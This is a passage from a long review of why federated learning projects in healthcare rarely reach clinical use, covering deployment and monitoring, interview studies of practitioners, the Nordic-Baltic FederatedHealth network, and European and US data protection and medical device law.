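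Garcia-Dias and colleagues used artificial X-rays, generated by AI models and drawn from a simulated archive. The project therefore needed no ethics review, and approval for real patient data remains untested. The average AUROC rose from about 0.96 to almost 1, which they take as a sign that the task was easy. They did not train a pooled model for comparison, and they do not treat their timings as a general estimate of the time federation adds.

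At a hospital that already runs the federated learning platform FLIP, a researcher starts a new project by writing one query and uploading some files. Adding a new hospital means installing the system, passing a security review, converting the records to OMOP and connecting the image archive. In Thailand, an outside contractor carried out the security review. The FLIP study shows that a second project can take little work, but it gives no figure for the work of joining, which probably matters more to a hospital deciding whether to start.

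### CODA and the work of translating records

The Québec network attempted that first step with real patient records. *CODA* (Mullie, Afilalo and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to install the network's platform at nine public hospitals during the pandemic. One withdrew because it had no IT staff to spare. The other eight installed it, but two had not supplied any patient data when the paper appeared.

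The greatest difficulty was translating old records into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The six hospitals that supplied data had made very different amounts of progress. The most advanced had converted all seven types of record the project tracked, with about 84 entries per patient. The one with the most patients, 557,082, had converted five types, with about ten entries per patient. Another had converted only one type. The total of more than a million patients is therefore a poor guide to how many have records complete enough to train on.

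CODA built a dashboard that showed current COVID-19 figures from live data at three hospitals. As in the query networks, counting was the easier task, which may be why the dashboard ran on live data while the federated learning ran on four simulated hospitals. Each simulated hospital held a random share of one American hospital's patients, so the close match between federated and pooled training (AUROC 0.82 and 0.81) was to be expected.

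A model can use only what every site records. Sommers and colleagues had to leave out insurance, preferred language, income and neighbourhood deprivation because one site or the other did not have them. These may have been the most useful variables for a model meant to find patients whose circumstances keep them from treatment.

### Bringing the model's output to clinicians

The second connection is needed once there is a model worth using. Staff have to see its output at a point when it can still change what they do. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2024) lists several such points in radiology: when a doctor orders a scan, when staff choose the scanner settings, just after the scan, while the radiologist reads it, and when the report goes back to the doctor. Software can move an urgent case up the queue only if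 it runs before the radiologist reaches that case.

An accurate model can be of little use if its results don't arrive when clinicians need them. Guy's and St Thomas' in London installed a commercial tool that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. About three months later, a study found that it saved radiologists no significant time, probably because they had to forward each image to it by hand. In contrast, software at the University of California, San Francisco, measures brain tumours automatically and has a report ready within ten minutes of receiving the scan, for the meeting where doctors discuss treatment. Gupta and colleagues do not present either tool as a product of federated learning.

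In published work, federated projects such as EXAM, FeTS and the NHS COVID-19 test stop before fitting their models into hospital systems and clinical work. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* describes a more complete plan than most. Its proposed system reads a surgical patient's record, calculates the risk of heart injury and sends the result to the hospital's early warning system, with federated training across three sites. The paper leaves the system's use in routine care to future work. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which reports on a model trained at two centres, also ends with a call for implementation studies.

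The hospital must also choose a cut-off. Federation complicates this choice because the same cut-off can create very different amounts of work at different hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each use a model on 1,000 patients, and it finds 90 per cent of sick patients and wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Sick patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
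| Healthy patients flagged | 160 | 196 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 53% | 8% |

Staff at hospital B would check about 12 patients for every real case, and many would soon ignore the alerts. A higher cut-off would reduce this work but miss more sick patients. Each hospital needs to choose its own cut-off with its staffing in mind.

The same result can also call for different responses at different sites. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a federation between a British blood donation service and a Dutch hospital. Both defined iron deficiency by the same level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, but the British data came from screening donors and the Dutch data from testing and monitoring patients. A donor with low iron might only need to wait before giving blood again, whereas a patient might need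 tests for internal bleeding.

Sommers and colleagues suggest that a social worker or patient navigator could contact people at risk of missing treatment before doctors settle on a plan. But they report results at two possible cut-offs without choosing one, so a hospital could not yet tell how many people its social workers would have to call.

### Watching for decline and withdrawing a faulty version

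A model's accuracy can fall at one hospital after deployment, and the average across the federation may barely change. Suppose a large hospital sees 600 sick patients a year, a small one sees 40, and the model detects 90 per cent of them at both. If the rate at the small hospital drops to 60 per cent, the combined rate falls only to 88 per cent.

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) proposes monitoring each site separately as well as the whole federation. Each site would report the model's accuracy and calibration there, along with any signs that its data had changed. A site that repeatedly failed its checks would stop contributing to training until someone had reviewed the problem. For each round, the coordinator would record which sites took part, the software version, the settings, the results at each site and whether anyone had approved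 the model. Hospitals would also track changes to the programs that prepare their data, since these can make an unchanged model perform worse. FLIP's developers saw something similar when a faulty preparation step fed X-rays to a model sideways, which lowered its scores without producing an error message.

Checking a model's accuracy in use requires reliable answers to compare its output against, as a benchmark does. A hospital could check a prediction of death within 30 days against its own records a month later. Outlines are harder to check, since RACOON's hospitals struggled to draw theirs consistently even once. A hospital without spare radiologists could watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of flagged patients, but these show only that something has changed.

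Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend releasing new versions of a model in stages. Sites first test the new version on their own data, then a few hospitals try it, and then all sites receive it. If accuracy falls or a privacy safeguard fails, all sites return to the last approved version. This is normal practice in commercial software, but Gorkhali and Shrestha based their design on a literature review and have not tested it in hospitals. They call for trials under realistic conditions, including sites dropping out.

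RACOON's experience suggests that returning quickly to an earlier version would be difficult. A software company can replace a program on its own servers within minutes, but in a federation each hospital holds its own copy of the model, so a withdrawal has to reach every one. There is also the question of who has the right to order it. In Leipzig, routine updates arrived late because of a file format, and some of CODA's hospitals had to audit new software versions for security. If a withdrawal had to follow the same route, doctors at some hospitals could keep using a faulty model after others had stopped. A safer design would let each hospital switch the model off immediately and install a replacement later.

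The most accurate method in RACOON averages the federated model with each hospital's own model, so if all 38 hospitals used it, they would be running 38 different combinations. If they returned to an earlier federated model, each hospital would have a new combination to test before use, unless it had kept the earlier results.

Someone also has to maintain the software for as long as the model stays in use. Garcia-Dias and colleagues checked the public code of the main platforms in September 2026 and found that four of eight general federated learning packages were no longer viable as open-source projects. CODA's developers had not changed their code for a year. Nobody had updated the public code of the FeTS tool since October 2023, although most of its sites had planned to reuse it.

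## What project staff report about the obstacles

People who run federated learning projects complain more about contracts, trust and staff time than about algorithms. The main evidence comes from interviews with 21 practitioners and from the members of a network in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Both accounts help explain why so few projects get past simulation, though neither measures the time or money lost to each obstacle.

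### Interviews and papers compared

Between May and September 2025, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations. Ten worked for platforms, which supply the software and often coordinate the project, and seven were researchers. Only four came from client organisations, which hold the data and would use the model.

Nine of the 21 people in the sample worked in healthcare, three in finance, and the others on general research or in several fields at once. Of the nine in healthcare, six worked for platforms, one was a researcher, and two came from client organisations, one with a background in public health statistics and the other in oncology. The sample includes no hospital lawyer, security officer or IT manager, although any of these can stop a project.

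To find out whether research deals with the same problems, Kuo and colleagues took the 200 most-cited papers that the academic search engine Semantic Scholar returned for "cross-silo federated learning". They listed the challenges in the abstracts, assigned keywords to each, and labelled the interview transcripts by topic. They then sorted the challenges into six areas: data, models, privacy, systems, incentives and general matters. From each area they took the most common challenge in the abstracts and the most common one in the interviews, which gave 12 to compare.

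| Challenge | In the papers | In the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending model updates | A main focus | Few people called it a major challenge |
| Differences between sites' data | A main focus | Widely known, but very few people worried about the effect on the model |
| Legal requirements | Little research | People consistently named them as a major obstacle |
| Awareness of federated learning | Less common than in interviews | A main concern; five people had trouble explaining technical ideas to clients |
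| Support from platforms | Less common than in interviews | A main concern |
| Trust between organisations | Less common than in interviews | A main concern; all 21 people relied on legal contracts |

The method probably exaggerates the contrast. Taking the top challenge from each side favours topics on which the two differ. Abstracts also focus on what is new in a paper, and few researchers could publish a method for making hospital managers aware of federated learning. The interviewers had prepared questions about trust, incentives and barriers to adoption.

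*Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* assumes that the participating centres already have matching variables and a common goal. It acknowledges that collaboration agreements, IT infrastructure and user training matter, but leaves them to each project.

The sample leans towards the platforms' concerns because it included ten platform staff and four people from client organisations. Platform staff talked more about systems, privacy and standards, while clients talked relatively more about models and data. Platform companies also have a commercial reason to stress that clients need education and outside support.

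### From the first idea to a running system

Kuo and colleagues follow projects through ideation, prototyping, evaluation and deployment. All four stages come before routine clinical use, since deployment here means running the training at remote sites. Eleven interviewees had worked on systems that reached deployment, including six of the nine in healthcare.

**Ideation** is the stage at which an organisation decides whether federated learning is worth trying. A manager at a healthcare platform said that the word "federated" confuses clients. Another manager, whose platform serves several fields, saw little point in approaching a hospital unless it already had a federated project or had medical staff who also did research and were keen on the method. One healthcare researcher found recruitment easier when clients had already made up their minds, and another healthcare interviewee said it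 was easier when the project paid clients to take part.

Projects that met an immediate need for data tended to do best. A finance researcher said one project failed because the researchers came to want it more than the company did.

Prototyping means building a small version to show managers what the method can do. Two interviewees in healthcare, two in finance and one from a general platform said prototyping began with file formats and variable names. The oncology interviewee described subtler differences between hospitals' CT scans, such as in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye.

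Prototypes also need sample data, which organisations may refuse to provide. A team working on fraud detection had to use typical industry figures from its interviews because its partner company would not disclose its own fraud rate. The prototype could therefore show that the software ran, but not how much the company would gain.

Evaluation covers accuracy, privacy and the terms of the partnership. Clients often want the federated model to match one trained on pooled data, even when they could never legally pool it, so nobody can check whether it does. Two healthcare interviewees said that differences between state or provincial laws made collaboration difficult. A third pointed out that each organisation's legal team must approve the project, so a dispute inside one organisation can delay all the others.

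*The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* reports a similar problem from Dutch workshops on reusing patient records. Participants said that hospitals, insurers and software suppliers interpreted the rules inconsistently and set their own conditions. The workshops covered AI development in general, so hospitals would probably face this obstacle whether or not they used federated learning.

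Each deployed system relied on a single trusted coordinator and on contracts between the members. A contract cannot prevent an attack on the model, but it gives the injured party a legal claim. One healthcare platform reassured its members with accreditations and clear rules, and did not use extra privacy techniques because its collaborations did not require them. Finance interviewees were more worried about the other members. One said that external clients would talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. Another interviewee hoped that blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, would remove the need to trust a coordinator.

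Deployment requires an understanding of machine learning, networks and hospital computer systems, and few people understand all three. A healthcare platform had built software that automatically found the other machines on a network, but hospital IT departments would not grant the administrator access it needed. The platform's interviewee expected colleagues would have to travel to some of the hospitals. Both healthcare clients worried about whether they could rely on results from other sites, even when no error had appeared.

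Few interviewees worried about computing costs, because most projects were small. One researcher mentioned datasets of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution. After deployment, the burden shifts to approvals. An interviewee in finance said that a regulated company must approve and monitor every new version of a model, and in a federation several organisations must do so.

### Three years in the Nordic-Baltic network

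Peltonen and Chomutare describe similar difficulties in their own project, FederatedHealth, a network of nine institutions in Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia. The project aimed to train language models on doctors' notes in five languages to find medical implants and detect harmful drug reactions.

According to the project page, *FederatedHealth, from the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research*, an MRI scanner can seriously injure or kill a patient who has the wrong kind of implant. Patients usually don't know which model they have, so specialists read through the whole record by hand. Hospitals in the Swedish county of Östergötland carry out about 30,000 MRI examinations, and 20 to 25 per cent of patients there have an implant.

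*Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) reports the first technical results. Six institutions ran sites, only two of them in hospitals. As a precaution, the team began with a public dataset and trained a model to pick out medical terms in text. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged terms that are correct with the share of real terms found. Using existing software, NVIDIA's Flare, the six connected sites reached 0.96, nearly matching the 0.97 of two simulated sites.

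Getting the institutions to work together took much longer. Configuring firewalls took weeks, and agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. Each site needed someone who understood the code that would run on its machines, and some sites had nobody who did. Several partners had to negotiate every technical decision, and every model update needed a security review. Having more partners makes this worse. If each pair among nine institutions had to settle a question separately, there would be 36 discussions. If one institution coordinates, there are eight, which may be why all the deployed systems in the interview study had a coordinator.

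Members of different professions also used the same terms, including "data quality" and "differential privacy", to mean different things. In Peltonen and Chomutare's example, a data scientist takes "differential privacy" to mean the mathematical guarantee, a clinician thinks of patient confidentiality, and a lawyer thinks of the article on research in European data protection law. A clinician who believes that differential privacy keeps every record secret might approve a project without asking how much noise it adds.

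The members also disagreed about what the network was for. Clinicians saw it as access to more patients, computer scientists saw an optimisation problem, lawyers saw a way of dividing liability, and administrators saw a cost. The members held repeated workshops to build a shared vocabulary, relied on people who knew more than one field, and used the code of conduct to align their expectations. The code is fairly general. It commits members to obey the law, report known biases and take responsibility for the quality of their data, and it refers disputes to a separate agreement.

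Peltonen and Chomutare write that most of the budget needs to go to coordination, governance and explaining the work across professions, but they don't report what the network spent. Chomutare and colleagues call the consortium's funds "not nearly enough" but also give no sum. A hospital planning a similar project would learn from these accounts that coordination is expensive, but not how many coordinators to hire.

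The institutions' resources also differed widely, from a single graphics processor to larger clusters. Peltonen and Chomutare propose accepting these differences and dividing members into three tiers.

| Tier | What the member has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Full partner | Expertise in all the relevant fields, computing capacity and data | Takes part in everything and supports the others |
| Contributing partner | Some of these | Works on selected tasks, with help where needed |
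| Specialist partner | A particular skill, dataset or piece of infrastructure | Supplies it, with full partners integrating it into the project |

A small hospital could then join without its own machine learning team. But full partners would do more of the work and probably have more say, like the "inner circle" that one healthcare interviewee described to Kuo and colleagues. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that federated learning may concentrate power in institutions that already have it. They say members must negotiate the tiers carefully, but do not report having tried them.

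### Who pays and who gains

Hospitals that could contribute the most to a federation often benefit the least from joining. Suppose any hospital that joins must spend 100 days of staff time on contracts, security checks and data preparation.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| AUROC of its own model | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the shared model | 0.85 | 0.82 |
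| Staff who can do the work | Ten people, full time | One person, one day a week |
| Time needed to join | Two weeks | Almost two years |

The large hospital could join quickly but has little reason to, while the small one has a good reason to join but would take much longer than the others to prepare. If the large hospital stays out, the shared model loses most of its data and the small hospital loses much of its gain. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the Brazilian study, in which mainly the smaller hospitals gained.

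Kuo and colleagues found that members often worried about this imbalance. Networks deal with it by admitting organisations of similar size, asking each for a similar amount of data and giving everyone the finished model. This seems fair to the members, but it shuts out the small hospitals that would benefit most.

A second difficulty is that members can benefit without doing their share. *Promoting Collaboration in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the shared model as a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped to produce it. A hospital could contribute little and still receive the model. It could also stay outside and borrow the model, which in RACOON would have reduced accuracy only a little.

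Huang and colleagues propose incentives for contributing and a way to share revenue among competitors. Other researchers have developed formulas for valuing each member's data. But the organisations and platforms in the interview study were not actively considering such methods. Kuo and colleagues came across only one real case in which anyone had estimated members' contributions, and academics made that estimate separately from the network. One healthcare platform preferred to ask first what every member would gain, and then whether a detailed calculation was necessary.

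Rivalry may matter less among public hospitals, which might be glad to see a smaller neighbour improve, but taking part still requires staff time. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 15 people in Thailand, mostly academics and technology developers, named a lack of staff time and weak incentives to share outside one's own organisation as obstacles to sharing health data for AI. Their answers covered data sharing in general, so federation did not create these problems, but it does add work for each site, such as maintaining a training machine, that a hospital would avoid by sending a single copy of its data.

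Outside money can get a project started. Nordic Innovation, a funding body, paid for the Nordic-Baltic network, and a national programme supported RACOON. A grant can cover the small hospital's 100 days, but the hospital must find money to keep the system running after the grant ends.

### Are the technical problems solved?

Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that the limiting factor is organisations' ability to work together, not algorithm design. Existing software connected their sites, but negotiations and misunderstandings slowed the project. They also point to EHDEN, which grew by investing in people and shared standards.

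Some of the best evidence that this claim is overstated comes from their own network. In *Barriers and Facilitators for Federated Health Data Networks*, Babic, Makhlysheva and colleagues (2025) studied the network's early phase, before the technical work began. They identified six groups of barriers and found that the two most critical were security and privacy concerns and technical infrastructure. Peltonen and Chomutare, who were among the co-authors, say in their later commentary that the early workshops accurately predicted the project's difficulties. They list security concerns, unequal infrastructure and complex coordination, of which only the last is purely organisational.

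The technical test succeeded, but it was easy because all the sites used the same public dataset and the team did not have to reconcile different record formats. Chomutare and colleagues state that they had not yet dealt with differences between the members' data and that work on a common data model was continuing. An F1 score of 0.96 under these conditions is weak evidence of how a model would perform on patient notes in five languages. Neither publication reports a finished model for finding implants or detecting drug reactions.

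Whether the main obstacles are technical or organisational and political probably depends on the type of data. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research argues that the biggest obstacles to sharing structured records, such as coded diagnoses, are organisational and political. It considers free text a serious technical challenge, because names and other identifying details can appear anywhere and privacy is difficult to guarantee. In a later article, the centre calls the first results encouraging but says that technical and legal barriers remain.

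Structured records also cause problems. VALO, a Nordic project on health data, ran a federated analysis of lung cancer records in the OMOP format, without training a model. *Results and lessons learned from a federated OMOP study*, published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, reports that coding practices varied and some of the information researchers needed was missing. This is hard to classify as a human or a technical problem, because staff decide what to record, but neither a better algorithm nor a better contract can fill the gaps afterwards.

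Many of the human obstacles also affect projects that pool their data. Peltonen and Chomutare say centralised projects often have worse problems with trust and coordination. If so, these obstacles help explain why hospitals seldom train models together by any method, but not why federated models in particular fail to reach patients. In the NHS COVID-19 project, for instance, only the pooled version of the test reached emergency departments.

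Project staff could settle part of the argument by recording the hours they spend on contracts, security reviews, data preparation and model training. These records would show which task took longest, and comparing them with similar records from a project that pooled its data would show how much of the work came from federation. Neither the interviews nor the Nordic-Baltic publications include such records.

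## Data protection and medical device law

Health data law still applies to a federated learning project, even though patient records stay inside the hospital. Each site needs permission to train on its records, and a model that guides treatment has to meet the rules for medical devices. None of these rules bans federated learning. But they were mostly written for a single organisation that holds the data or builds the product, and they are open enough to interpretation that one cautious legal department can hold up a whole federation.

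### Permission to train on local records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the very similar law the UK kept after leaving the EU, cover any operation on personal data. Training a model on patient records therefore counts as processing even if no record leaves the hospital. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026), in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, interviewed 19 experts who had built or taken part in federated health networks, and the experts agreed on this point. One called the idea that there are no legal issues if the data don't move "a gross simplification".

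To process health data, a hospital needs both a general legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9, which otherwise forbids such processing. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, Schmalhorst and colleagues, 2023) names explicit patient consent and scientific research as two exceptions that suit medical research. Consent is hard to get for old records. A hospital with 50,000 past patients would have to trace and ask them all, and those who replied might differ medically from those who did not. The research exception avoids these problems, but it depends on safeguards in EU or national law, so a hospital in one country may be able to use it more easily than its partner in another.

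Public hospitals can often rely on their public duties as the general ground for processing data, while private ones may rely on their "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, explains how to test such interests in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An organisation has to name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Federated learning helps because a hospital can argue that it chose a less intrusive method than pooling the data. The AEPD adds that local processing may also make a project look more proportionate in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The EDPB's opinion does not cover Article 9,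 and a hospital that passes this test still needs an exception under that article to process health data.

Ethics approval is a separate requirement, and its rules differ between countries. Several experts interviewed by Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani said that ethics committees had limited understanding of federated networks. Committees also want a precise description of the processing early on, when the technical design is still changing. In one project, the approval stated that AI developers would not access the data, which became a problem once the team started building the network. The expert who described the project explained that researchers often want to look at a sample before deciding whether a dataset is worth applying for.

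Fröhlich, Funck Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, estimate that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements can easily take one to two years, which is a third to two-thirds of a three-year grant. The estimate is the judgement of ten specialists from research institutes and two drug companies. It applies to research on health data in general, and a project that pooled its records instead of using federated learning would face most of the same steps.

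### Whether model parameters count as personal data

A hospital's lawyers need to know whether the model updates it sends are personal data or anonymous. The GDPR applies to the hospital, but it extends to the coordinator's server only if the updates are personal data.

According to the EDPB, regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract information about the people in the training data, or obtain it, even by accident, by querying the model. Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. The organisation that claims anonymity has to document it, for example by showing how it limited the data it collected and how well the model resisted attacks.

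A federation has to ask whether each site's updates count as personal data, and then ask the same about the global model. Brauneck and colleagues reviewed 56 publications from 2016 to 2022 and concluded that unprotected local models should count as personal data, because a local model can carry traces of one hospital's patients. They are less clear about global models, which mix the contributions of several sites. They call these "likely" personal data in their abstract but describe the matter as uncertain in their discussion. The literature they reviewed was also thin, since 50 of the 56 publications covered only the legal or only the technical side.

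The privacy risk probably depends heavily on the model. The federation between the US Veterans Affairs health system and Boston Medical Center trained 29 parameters on more than 5,000 patients, so its model has little capacity to memorise any one patient's data. EXAM, the COVID-19 model, was a neural network that read X-rays, and its smallest site had 24 cases. A regulator would have more reason to worry about that site's updates. The AEPD wants controllers to assess the risk when they design the system, but by then a team may not know how large its model will be or which hospitals will join.

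The German RACOON hospitals agreed by contract to treat model parameters as non-patient data, so staff know how to handle the parameters and the partners do not have to debate the point in every training round. The contract cannot settle the parameters' legal status, because regulators consider whether anyone could extract personal data from them. It may still help indirectly, since extraction is less likely if the contract limits who can see the updates and bans attempts to identify patients. Outsiders are not bound by these terms, so the protection is lost if the partners publish the model, as the FeTS team did with its final brain tumour model.

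In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's name, are not always personal data, as Jacquemin (2026) explains in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. Their status depends partly on whether the organisation holding them can get the information needed to identify someone. A coordinator without the key to the codes could therefore argue that it does not hold personal data, even though the same data are personal in the hospital's hands. Jacquemin still advises caution, especially with rare diseases and small groups of patients.

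Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani finished their interviews before that ruling, but their experts had already encountered the problem. Members of a network each judged the data by their own ability to identify patients, so they disagreed about which operations the GDPR covered. One expert described "functionally anonymous" data, a British working concept with no basis in legislation, which combines pseudonymised data with access controls and training for researchers.

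Whether the model's parameters count as personal data also determines how one hospital's mistake affects the others. Suppose five of six hospitals had a valid legal ground for training and the sixth did not. Under the EDPB's reasoning, if the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use, and the sixth hospital's fault should not affect the others. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that uses it must show that it appropriately checked how the developers trained it. Regulators can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, which could mean deleting the model. The partners could not simply remove the sixth hospital's contribution, because its updates influenced every later round of training at the other sites, so they would probably have to retrain without it.

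### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR puts most duties on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor only carries out a controller's instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree who does what, including who informs patients and answers their requests.

Suppose three hospitals and a university plan a model to predict strokes. The university chooses the software, helps define the question and runs the server, but never sees a patient record. It may still be a joint controller, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. Patients can exercise their rights against any joint controller, whatever the contract between the controllers says. A controller that shares responsibility for harm may have to pay the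 full compensation and then recover the others' shares.

Van Veen, Boeckhout and colleagues (2024), in *Joint controllers in large research consortia*, read the court's decisions and the EDPB's guidelines as indicating that every partner in a research consortium would be a joint controller. They propose a "funnel" model to separate the real controllers from the other partners. The choice between these approaches could determine whether a university that only organises the annual meeting of a 30-member consortium shares responsibility for millions of records.

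Existing projects assign data protection roles differently. *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* describes a network that analyses several countries' stroke registries, in which each registry or hospital is a controller and the platform's operators are processors. The network sends out only aggregate results and suppresses any based on fewer than ten people. *NAVIGATOR* describes an Italian regional biobank of cancer images whose partners are joint controllers because they decide the purposes and means of processing together. Both choices can be right. Jacquemin notes that a central aggregator can be a controller, a joint controller or a processor, and that the technical design alone does not determine which.

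One expert interviewed by Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani considered the operator of the central infrastructure a controller, while others considered it a processor. The experts also disagreed about whether researchers who use a network without seeing the records are controllers. One doubted that making these researchers controllers would protect patients any better, since the researchers have little influence over the security of the data.

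The GDPR applies in every EU country, but it lets each country add conditions for genetic and health data, and research ethics law is largely national. One expert pointed out that a project with five institutions in five countries would have to follow five legal frameworks. Another recalled that lawyers in different countries took a long time to approve a data-sharing agreement. The lawyers had less trouble with the individual sites than with the central node, where they had to define how users would get access and what its hosts were responsible for.

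Some of the uncertainty may come from gaps in specialists' knowledge rather than from the law. For *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (2024), Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed seven experts on federated learning and seven on the GDPR in 2021. Six of the seven technical experts had no experience with the GDPR, and six of the seven GDPR experts had no experience with federated learning. Many were unsure whether the regulation applied. They agreed that federated learning exposes less data than traditional methods, but thought it made accountability harder because several parties share responsibility. Half the experts worked in the Netherlands, so the study cannot show how interpretations of the GDPR differ between countries. Lieftink and colleagues suggest that legal uncertainty might slow adoption, but they base this partly on blockchain research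 and did not measure it.

### What the European Health Data Space changes

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). It gives researchers a common route to using health records for purposes other than the patient's own care, known as "secondary use". The dates below come from the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* and, for the general start in 2027, from the law firm Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* (2026).

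| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | General date of application, and the Commission's deadline for several detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Secondary-use rules start for most data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Secondary-use rules start for the remaining data, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the secondary-use network |

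A researcher will apply to a health data access body for a permit and then analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which nobody may download personal data. Researchers will get pseudonymised records only if anonymous ones are not enough for their purpose. Patients can opt out, although some uses in the public interest may override their choice under strict safeguards. A single permit system could replace some of a federation's separate negotiations over access.

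The ban on downloads could also block training. If an update counts as personal data, it cannot leave the secure environment, and the coordinator has nothing to average. Fröhlich and colleagues report that Finland's secure environments do not let results or model parameters enter or leave automatically, which currently keeps Finnish registry data out of federated analysis. Manual checks would hardly help. EXAM trained for 200 rounds, so if officials took one working day to approve each export, a site would wait 40 weeks.

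Fröhlich and colleagues want the EHDS to require environments that support federated learning. Jacquemin reports that the EU is already testing a federated model for the EHDS. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani point out that the regulation does not override institutions' contractual access arrangements, so existing networks may keep their own rules. Hospitals may therefore have two routes to the same records for some years, each with its own paperwork.

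### HIPAA and the Justice Department rule

In the United States, the main federal health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule binds hospitals, insurers and companies that handle records for them. A hospital that wants to use identifiable records for research generally needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. This applies even if the records stay inside the hospital, as they do in federated learning. A hospital can use records to improve its own care without authorisation, but a study across several hospitals that aims to produce general knowledge counts as research.

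HIPAA does not cover records that a hospital has de-identified. The hospital can de-identify them by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The rule does not mention model parameters. An expert could perhaps certify a federation's model updates in the same way, which would give a hospital's lawyers a document to rely on. European lawyers have no equivalent certification, and records that count as de-identified under HIPAA may still be pseudonymised personal data under the GDPR.

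Since 8 April 2025, the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted commercial deals that give access to large amounts of Americans' data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to those countries. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 Americans and to genomic data on more than 100, counted over 12 months. De-identified and encrypted data count too, so a dataset outside HIPAA can still fall under this rule.

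The rule forbids selling or licensing such data to these parties. It allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts if the American side meets federal security requirements. Suppose an American federation with 16,000 patients hires a Chinese-owned cloud company to run its server. If the company could access patient records, the contract would be restricted. If it handled only model updates, the contract's status would depend on whether those updates give access to the underlying data, which the rule does not settle for federated learning. However, one of the rule's examples treats licensing a trained algorithm to obtain its training data as evasion. The rule exempts federally funded research and some clinical studies, and it largely does not restrict collaborations that involve no payment. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a hospital has good reason to check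 every foreign partner and supplier.

### Who is the manufacturer of a shared model

A model that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer is the party that develops the device, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The manufacturer has to run a quality system, prove that the device is safe and effective, and monitor it after sale. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks this work. A federation has no manufacturer unless one party agrees to take on the role. That party is then responsible for a model trained on other participants' records, which it has never seen.

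Hospitals can make devices for their own patients under lighter rules if they meet certain conditions, including not transferring the device to another legal entity. A hospital that trains a model on its own records can meet this condition. If six hospitals train a model together, it is unclear whether each has made its own device or they have transferred one device among themselves. Hospitals that belong to one legal entity would not have this problem, which gives them an advantage over independent partners.

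The EU's AI Act adds another set of roles, including provider and deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer uses it. The Act treats AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body as high-risk, and the device's manufacturer is normally the provider. As a deployer, a hospital that uses the model has to follow the instructions, assign staff to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

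The provider must also show that the training data are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, which is difficult for a federation. Brauneck and colleagues considered a requirement for completely error-free data almost impossible to meet and recommended rules on how sites check their data instead. The AEPD suggests some checks that do not require seeing the records, such as comparing statistical summaries from the sites or testing whether a site's update improves the global model. These checks have limits. In the FeTS brain tumour project, the coordinators noticed some errors in the tumour outlines only after training.

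The AI Act became law in August 2024 and generally applies from 2 August 2026. The original text applied the high-risk rules to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices. A team planning to certify a model needs to check which of these proposals have become law.

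Data protection law already applies when hospitals start training a model together. Device certification becomes an issue only when somebody wants to use the model on patients, and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Device law and the AI Act can therefore help explain why models trained in real federations stay out of routine clinical use, but not why so few researchers move from simulated to real federations.

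### Updates after approval and harm to patients

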